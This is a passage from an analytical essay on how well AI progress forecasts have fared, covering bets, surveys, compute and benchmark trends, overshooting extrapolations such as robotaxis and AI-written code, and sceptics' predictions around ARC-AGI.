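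The participants were not generally pessimistic about technology either. Depending on the group, they expected machines to be removing 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Neither individual forecasters nor the groups' median forecasts beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a formula that predicted no change also did well on those.

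The olympiad was the subject of a well-known public disagreement too. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in one of the years 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, gave at least 16%. A standard way to compare two such forecasts after the event happens is

credit = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

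Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit, which is enough to double someone's trust in him relative to Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Both thought gold was unlikely, so both erred low. Christiano had warned that the result would reveal little about trend extrapolation, because olympiad results had almost no trend to extrapolate. He called it a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

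### What surveys can tell

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023. Researchers gave earlier dates in the second survey for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for the other 11. On average, the date by which a task had an even chance of being feasible moved one year earlier. Because a year had passed between the surveys, the expected wait shrank by two years. The researchers evidently thought that their field's earlier forecast dates had been too late, but the revision doesn't test either set of forecasts against results, and both may have been wrong.

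The wording also makes such surveys hard to score. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) explains that AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. If a lab demonstrates the task before the predicted date, the prediction was too late. If the date passes without a demonstration, the task may still have been feasible but not worth anyone's time. It is therefore much easier to prove that a prediction was too late than that it was too early. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked instead when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which anyone can check.

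### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Both groups gave a median of about 20% by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040 among the experts. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, about 14 months after the panel answered.

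The question is still open under the panel's rules, however. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't approve the proof before late 2028. Approval took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier case. A similar delay would make the official answer for 2030 "no", and people who had given the event a low probability would score well for a forecast that was wrong about AI.

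Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, used the two-year rule to put the chance for 2027 at 2%. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on that forecast was a remark by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland wasn't sure how much AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks mattered. He therefore relied mainly on his judgement of Hassabis's credibility, which is neither trend extrapolation nor bottleneck reasoning.

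### Reasoning without written steps

*Think Fast* measured time horizons for questions that models must answer immediately. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that came before GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about three minutes. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for Astra, using only mathematics questions.

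These estimates depend a good deal on assumptions, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks and too few hard questions were left. When the researchers fitted the usual curve to the real short-answer results, they got 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the interval. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave nine minutes instead. All of these figures are above seven minutes, so the forecast for 2028 was too low. Whether Astra has reached the level forecast for the end of the decade depends on how it would do on hard questions that have not yet been written.

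### Why most of the errors were low

Extrapolating METR's long-run trend gave forecasts that were too low because growth sped up after the period that dominated the data. The forecasts for MATH and the olympiad were too low because people had almost no measurements and underestimated what language models could learn. Only the first error is a failure of extrapolation. Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has so far avoided it by extending a recent trend.

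Counting the forecasts that were too low overstates the evidence, because many of them overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, the olympiad appears in both the tournament and Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky, and the same few models set most of the records. Much of the table reflects one surprise, which is how quickly language models became good at mathematics. People are also more likely to revisit a forecast after a dramatic miss.

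None of the forecasts in the table relies on bottleneck reasoning alone. The closest examples are from the AI Digest participants who expected the Cybench tasks to be hard, and they guessed too low. But few sceptical claims about coding or reasoning came with a date and a score. Someone who says that AI can't automate research until continual learning is solved hasn't predicted any benchmark result, so high scores don't refute the claim. It would be unfair to count every low survey answer against people who make such claims, or to credit them with accuracy when they made no forecast.

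A forecast can't be checked without a clear score, so the table also covers the kind of work at which AI improves fastest. Cotra points out that the ten tasks for 2026 were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured robustness, or how well image classifiers cope with deliberately misleading inputs. The score was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%. One result from 2022 is weak evidence, but it fits with the slow improvement in reliability that Narayanan's group found later.

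### Benchmark forecasts and full automation

Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks has so far been a poor guide to whose longer-term forecasts are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. A possible explanation from Epoch AI is that two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about automation because only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it. The 2022 tournament similarly found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and participants' views on risks by 2100.

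Cotra's forecasts treat progress on individual tasks separately from the automation of AI research. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. After hearing that this seemed a bit high, Cotra decided in March that it was about right again, because no solid trend could still rule it out. By August, AI had completed several tasks earlier than expected, but Cotra still didn't think this automatically called for a higher probability.

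Under the January forecast's definition, the leading company would have to lose all its technical staff and see its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to run that experiment, so anyone scoring the forecast will have to estimate what would have happened. They would need to know how much the staff still contribute, which is what believers in the trend and believers in a bottleneck disagree about.

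## When extrapolation overshot

Forecasts of coding and mathematics benchmarks have mostly been too low, but some forecasters have extended a real trend and predicted too much progress. Trend forecasts made today can fail for the same reasons.

A failed forecast is evidence about extrapolation only if it was based on a trend. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. He got the figure by counting cars and assumed that Tesla would finish the software in time. No trend in the software's reliability suggested it would be ready in 2020, so the failure is evidence of Musk's overconfidence and has little bearing on extrapolation.

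If AI reaches the predicted level eight months late, the forecaster misjudged the timing. The extrapolated curve itself is wrong if growth settles at a much slower rate than predicted, because the gap between forecast and reality then widens every year.

### Computing power after 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years but warned that cost would eventually limit it. A few weeks later, its cofounder Greg Brockman was less guarded, telling a congressional committee, "We expect this trend to continue" (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He added that substantial increases were possible every year for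 at least five years.

The compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Growth then resumed, though more slowly than before 2018. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the doubling time for the training compute of leading language models since 2020 at 5.2 months.

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³ calculations to train. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as the 2018 trend implied, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken 2.7 × 10³¹. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 50,000 times less. On the 2018 trend, a run of that size would have come in early 2021, about four and a half years sooner. The forecast was wrong about the rate of growth, and the gap is still widening because compute now doubles every 5.2 months rather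 than every 3.4.

One person had worked out the problem within two months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, since computing power per experiment was growing much faster than chips were getting cheaper. The trend could then last for

years left = (years per tenfold rise in cost) × log₁₀(most anyone would pay / present cost)

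Carey estimated that the cost was then about $10 million and that a technology company could pay at most $20 billion, which would let the trend continue for roughly four years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP could sustain it for five or six. Much cheaper hardware might add another three or four years, so the limit was ten years.

Carey was right about the cause, but as he pointed out, these were upper limits, and the trend broke long before reaching them. Training GPT-3 in 2020 probably cost between $5 million and $12 million. Companies could have paid far more, but they had no product that would earn the money back. Once they had one, spending rose sharply. According to Quartz (2026), Brockman testified that OpenAI's spending on computing had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to a projected $50 billion in 2026.

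The measured period was also unusual. The last points on OpenAI's chart included DeepMind's Go programs, which used far more computing power than anything else at the time. Over the longer period from 2012 to early 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months.

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If AI had needed ten times as much computing power every year to keep improving, and nobody could keep paying for that, progress should have slowed, but it didn't slow much. While computing power fell thousands of times short of the 2018 trend, forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Brockman's failed forecast was about computing power, an input to AI progress, and companies found other ways to improve their models.

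### Self-driving cars

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person takes over, which the industry calls a disengagement. Waymo (2017) reported that its rate fell from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, and Waymo (2019) reported a rate of 0.09 for 2018, or one takeover every 11,000 miles. The distance between takeovers had therefore roughly doubled each year, on average.

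This is a looser case of extrapolation, because few people fitted a line to these figures and read off a date. But rapid progress encouraged a widespread belief around 2015 that young children would never need to learn to drive. By 2020, many people in the industry thought general self-driving was at least ten years away. Waymo began carrying the public without a driver in part of the Phoenix area that year, and opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. The technology arrived years later than expected in a few cities, and the delay is much longer everywhere else.

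The main cause was that the rarest situations were the hardest. Waymo (2016) had already explained that "the final 10%" of driving takes much more time and experience to master. Rare failures also give engineers little to learn from. Waymo drove 1.2 million miles in California in 2018 with one takeover per 11,000 miles, so its engineers had about 110 failures to study. If its cars had failed once per million miles, they would have had about one.

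The takeover rate was also a poor measure of the goal. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called it "a messy statistic" because companies reported different things, and Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) considered the figures poor for comparing companies. General Motors' Cruise drove 5,205 miles per takeover in 2018 and 20,110 in the second half of 2019. VentureBeat reported that Cruise credited both upgrades and changed testing procedures, so nobody outside the company could tell how much better the cars were. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

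### Larger pretrained models

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each big increase in pretraining produced a far more useful model, and many people expected the next one to do the same. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was then OpenAI's largest model. It knew more and wrote more naturally than its predecessors, but smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers that July in favour of a much cheaper model.

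Forecasters had also expected training runs to keep growing. *AI 2027*, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027*, described a leading company with a model trained using 10²⁷ calculations and new data centres that could handle a run of 10²⁸. Grok 4's training run used half as many calculations as the first figure and a twentieth as many as the second. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, though they were very unsure because companies keep such details secret.

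Data and cost both contributed. Two months before GPT-4.5 came out, Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Bigger models also cost more to run. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which does not directly measure its usefulness, so GPT-4.5 could disappoint users even if its loss fell as predicted.

But a forecaster who stopped expecting AI progress for these reasons would have made a worse mistake. As OpenAI told the Senate, it could now also improve models by giving them more computing power when they answered. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. People who expected pretraining alone to sustain progress were wrong about the method, but the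 total gain was more than twice what pretraining would have produced at its usual pace.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, and possibly "essentially all" of it within twelve (Fortune, 2025). This is a borderline case of extrapolation, because Amodei was describing rapid progress in coding but didn't publish a curve. Anthropic has since released figures that show the curve.

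Before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. A share can't grow exponentially for long, so it makes more sense to track the odds:

odds = AI's share / (1 − AI's share)

If the share started at 3%, the odds rose from 0.03 to 4 in 15 months, which is seven doublings at about two months each. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the odds had to reach 9 by September 2025, which would have taken just over eight doublings in six months, or one every three weeks. He correctly predicted that the share would rise steeply, but he expected it to rise about three times faster than it did.

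How late the forecast was depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) concluded, seven months after the forecast, that AI was not writing 90% of code even at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said on X in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. The lower figure from May covers only merged code. Anthropic calls it conservative, partly because the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by other software. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that the company's leadership estimates the share at more than 90% when scripts and experimental code are included.

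At Anthropic, the forecast probably came true between one and eight months late by the broad measure. By the narrow measure, it was at least eight months late if the share was still below 90% in May. Amodei was talking about the world's code, and for that the forecast was wrong. If the company that makes Claude Code hadn't reached 90% by the deadline, the rest of the industry surely hadn't.

The models' limited ability explains some of the delay, since Anthropic's staff still thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025. Outside the labs, adoption was probably the larger obstacle, because a company has to choose a tool, approve it and change how its programmers work. At the time of the forecast, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected AI to write 20–30% of code because he thought it could do little in complicated cases. He was right to expect less than 90% by the deadline,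 but his reason was the models' limited ability, which lasted about a year at Anthropic.

### The parts of *AI 2027* that ran late

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but some of its predictions missed by much more than others. It forecast that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual best score at 74.5%, which is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, and by June 2026 Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated, so AI reached 85% between six months and a year later than forecast. The remaining problems were the hardest, and Anthropic notes that mistakes in a benchmark's questions and answers often keep scores below 100%.

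The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, although its revenue was slightly ahead.

The scenario also had AI speeding up software research by 1.5 times in early 2026, as Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. This was too high, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated the starting point, an error that raises every later estimate even if the growth rate is right.

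Other forecasters on the project had been more cautious. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed to the project's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's own forecasters did. The model gave December 2028, but Lifland put his median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. Knowing that models tend to leave things out improved his forecast, even though he hadn't named a bottleneck.

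### Sorting the causes

| Forecast | Late or wrong | Main causes | Did anyone name a cause beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months | Wrong about the rate; about 50,000-fold short by July 2025 | Cost; a short fast period | Cost, yes |
| Self-driving cars replace drivers by about 2020 | Late by years in a few cities, longer elsewhere | Rare cases; a poor measure | Rare cases, yes |
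| Larger pretrained models keep bringing big gains | Wrong about pretraining alone | Data and cost; a poor measure | Data, yes |
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, by one to eight months or more; wrong for the industry | Slow adoption; limited ability | Limited ability, yes |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Late by six months to a year | The last problems were hardest | Not specifically |

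Bottleneck reasoning worked well for identifying causes but badly for predicting when they would take effect. Carey predicted a limit that arrived years earlier than he expected. Waymo's warning about the last 10% gave no date, and Sutskever's came when the results of the next model were almost in. These cases were also chosen because the extrapolations failed, which makes the correct warnings easier to pick out afterwards from the many obstacles people named that didn't stop progress.

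### What could slow the time-horizon trend

Slow adoption can't directly affect METR's trend, because METR tests the models itself. It also matters little for automated research, since a lab can adopt its own tools within months, as Anthropic did.

Rare failures and poor measures are more likely to undermine the conclusion drawn from a trend than to stop the trend itself. A 50% time horizon can keep doubling while agents still occasionally make a mistake that ruins a project, and Naam's comparison suggests that METR's tasks already overstate what agents can do in companies' own research.

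Cost could slow the trend itself. OpenAI's projected spending of $50 billion for 2026 is triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If spending tripled every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028, which is more than 1% of US GDP, Carey's limit for a government's largest experiment. OpenAI seems to expect slower growth. Its internal forecast implies that its data-centre capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year up to 2027, down from threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Across the industry, the computing power of newly sold chips grew sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

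Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that companies will reach the limit around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 6.5. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips, and even if they didn't, better algorithms could keep time horizons growing.

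The fast recent pace could also be temporary. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet stopped following the curve. But the compute trend hadn't slowed by May 2018 either, after six years of growth, and it broke almost immediately afterward. Time horizons have doubled every three or four months for only about half that long.

From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, training compute doubled every eight months on average, 2.4 times slower than the rate OpenAI had measured. If the time-horizon trend slowed by the same factor, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 8.5. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would then reach a working month in spring 2028 instead of summer 2027, and ten working years in 2033 instead of 2029.

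## Sceptics' predictions and the charge of moving goalposts

Few sceptics name a date, so their forecasts are harder to score than those of people who extend trends. Gary Marcus is the main exception, because he has repeatedly offered to bet on his doubts.

### Marcus's bets

In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence (AGI) hadn't arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus had proposed five tasks, including answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Musk would have won if AI could do three of them by 2029, but he never took the bet.

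Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. He based this on the growth of computing hardware coming online, which he thought was increasing at least tenfold every nine months. Marcus publicly rejected the forecast in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus would have won, since at the end of 2025 the best model on METR's chart had an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a person five hours. Musk had drawn a conclusion about intelligence from a trend in hardware, with no measurement connecting the two.

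In December 2024, Marcus found someone who would bet: Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage will give $20,000 to charity. Otherwise, Marcus will give $2,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

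An ordinary adult or a trained specialist can do seven of the tasks, such as following the plot of a film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to produce Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help. An AI that did all of the first seven would still have to do one of these three. This may be why users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, while giving AI a 99% chance of being able to answer questions about a novel before 2030.

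In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. But under the bet's rules, a task counts if AI could do it with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, whether or not anyone has tried. AI looks closest to succeeding at the video-game task. That same week, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved able to learn unfamiliar games without instructions, in fewer moves than most people need. Those games are simple and turn-based, though, and the bet requires "almost any new video game".

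### One year at a time

Marcus also publishes predictions every year and grades them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged that his seven main predictions for 2024 had all been roughly right, with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception. They included a price war, modest corporate adoption and no massive advance beyond GPT-4. By his count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 also held, including that AGI would not arrive, models would still make things up, and agents would still be unreliable.

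Some of these are hard to grade, since "modest" and "unreliable" have no agreed threshold. Many predict that something won't happen within a year, and most trend forecasters would have predicted the same. Suppose a sceptic gives a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2025 and a trend forecaster gives 97%. The sceptic gains log₂(0.99/0.97), or about 0.03 bits, by the measure that gave Yudkowsky one bit for the olympiad result.

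Marcus's prediction about agents deserves more credit, because several executives had publicly predicted the opposite. Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that the chief executive of Salesforce had promised a "digital labor revolution", but OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport argues that no other kind of work got an equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Marcus was therefore right about office work in general, but automated AI research depends much more on coding than on other office work.

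For 2026 and 2027 he again predicted no AGI. He also expected to be less accurate than before, because researchers were trying more varied approaches, which he thought might lead to real progress.

### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn, however large it became, that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He believed that no text explained this. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could correctly answer questions about such situations.

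LeCun may still be right that language models plan badly in the physical world, since describing what happens to a table is easier than moving one. But his failed prediction also counts against the reason he gave for it, because either some text did contain the information or a model could work it out from text about other things.

LeCun has also said that AI lacks "cat-level intelligence", which JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* explains in terms of navigating, remembering and planning. GPT-6 Astra does all three inside a simple game, but nobody can score LeCun's claim because he hasn't specified how well an AI would have to do them to match a cat.

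### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best record of how a sceptic's position has held up as new models appeared, because he built them to isolate the ability he thought AI systems lacked. Each version is easy for ordinary people and was hard for the AI systems available when it was released.

| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | Early score | Later score |
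|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with rules that take several steps | 3% (o3, spring 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Work out an unexplained game and win it | 0.26% (best model, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

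The latest scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests.

Anyone who extrapolated the trend in ARC-AGI-1 scores would have underestimated o3. The best score for an ordinary language model rose from 0% to 5% in four years, and then o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Six months earlier, he had claimed that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can check what would have happened without OpenAI, but it is odd that a company he blamed for delaying progress built the first system to do well on his test.

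Chollet was right about the narrower claim that training larger models on more text wouldn't solve these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the 2019 version in March 2026. But his argument gave no indication that reasoning models would soon overcome this limitation.

Independent teams have also caught up on ARC-AGI-2, using systems that run offline. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

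### The fall of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games whose players are told neither the rules nor the goal. At its launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for AI and 100% for people. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single move did but misinterpreted the game as a whole.

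In posts quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex, Chollet predicted that frontier models would master the test in about a year, depending on how hard companies tried. In September, after about six months, he wrote that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. He also brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

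ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a second expectation that failed. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even when the systems solved a game. But Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the one the benchmark supports. ARC Prize now publishes both. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models, but a lab automating its research would use whatever software worked best, so the higher score matters more for automated research.

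### The AI effect

The charge against sceptics, which is much older than language models, is that whenever AI passes a test, they decide that the test never measured the ability. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". In *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI, Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern, now called the AI effect. Each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking.

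Astra revived the argument. One participant in the Hacker News discussion suggested that ARC-AGI was on its third version because its creator would never accept that AGI had been achieved, and predicted a fourth. Others replied that passing ARC-AGI was never meant to show that AGI had been achieved.

A similar charge applies to AI research. In 2024 Owen's interviewees expected engineering to drive automation, in 2025 many doubts were about having ideas, and by late 2026 much of the doubt was about choosing problems. The lab researcher who told Field and colleagues that earlier objections "just turned out to be false" might see this as a retreat. But Owen's interviewees had already separated planning from engineering and called both vital, so people who say that AI still can't choose problems are using a requirement that researchers described before agents became good at coding.

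Some optimists have the opposite problem. Another frontier-lab researcher in the same interviews thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine-learning research and development). Models have since become very good at coding, and people still direct the research. Companies also gain from declaring a goal reached. Marcus predicted with high confidence that people would keep weakening the definition of AGI in 2025.

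### Why a test can wear out

The best reply to the charge is that a system may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In 1979, for example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 by brute-force search, could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had believed. He was right to stop using it as a test of general intelligence, even though critics could call that moving the goalposts.

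Benchmarks also become less informative when developers optimise for them. In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett compares them to hospitals that are rewarded for shorter stays and start sending patients home too early. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something similar happened to its first two tests. When its staff checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until few of the official ones differed much from its training data.

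None of this allows a sceptic to ignore a pass. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and one without it would find another way to pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, then

chance that it has the ability = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%

If it fails, the chance drops to about 1%. If you then learn that the developer had trained on similar puzzles, you might raise the 20% to 60%, and a pass would raise your estimate only from 10% to 14%. To stay at 10%, you would have to believe that models without the ability were just as likely to pass as models with it. In that case, earlier failures weren't evidence of a missing ability either.

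### Telling the two apart

A sceptic who replaces a test may be improving the measurement or protecting a belief. One clue is whether they stated the criterion before the result, because almost any result looks unimpressive to someone who can choose the standard afterwards. Another is whether they revised their probability or date after AI passed the old test, as the calculation shows they should. Finally, the new test should follow from the original reason for doubt. Someone who doubted AI because it learns inefficiently can reasonably ask for a better test of efficient learning, but not for a robot that folds clothes.

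Chollet does well on most of this. The ARC-AGI-3 paper defined beating the test as matching people's efficiency on games the AI had never seen. ARC Prize says it also made clear at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Chollet publicly changed his views after o3 and again after Astra. The move from grids to games follows from his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, since a player who has to explore must also decide what to learn.

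He was less consistent about the first version, and read much less into success after a system had achieved it than he had before. In 2019 he wrote that a program with human-level results on ARC would mean an AI could be taught a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. In January 2025, weeks after o3's result, he called the same test the most basic one possible and thought that passing it revealed little about a system's intelligence.

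The next version could be harder to defend. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That gives the series a possible end, even though the ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". But ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, neither of which ordinary people can do easily. Such tests could be very useful for forecasting automated research, but failing them would no longer show that an AI can't do something most people can.

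Marcus stated his criteria early and has kept them fairly stable. Some tasks in his bet with Brundage go back to those he offered Musk. A later clarification made the mathematics task easier by replacing "arbitrary" proofs with 20 papers that rely on mathematics already available in computer-checked form.

It is harder to tell what would change Marcus's mind before the judges rule. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra a genuine advance and also "extraordinarily vindicating", because it wrote down a symbolic model of each game as it played. In April he had similarly praised Claude Code as the biggest advance in AI since the language model. His main question about Astra, how robust its new ability is, follows from his 2018 argument that neural networks fail far from their training examples. But no result can count against him if he treats failures as evidence that neural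 networks are inadequate and successes as evidence that they needed symbols. Astra's symbols were notes in a shorthand that the model made up. This isn't clearly the hybrid he had recommended, which combines a neural network with a separate rule-following program. As Marcus acknowledges, OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works, so he can't yet know that it vindicates him.

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 also test both men's positions. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified, and the ARC-AGI-3 paper allowed that AI could automate any field in which the model knows enough and can check its answers exactly. Mathematics fits both descriptions, so the proofs don't refute either. They do challenge the paper's other claim, that inventions which change a field were "still well outside our reach", because Moshkovitz found a completely new construction in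 the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

### The same questions for trend forecasters

Trend forecasters also change their measures. METR has replaced its tasks more than once, mainly because too few of them were still hard for the models. But it published the old and new doubling times together, so readers can see how much the change mattered. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra allow the same kind of comparison.

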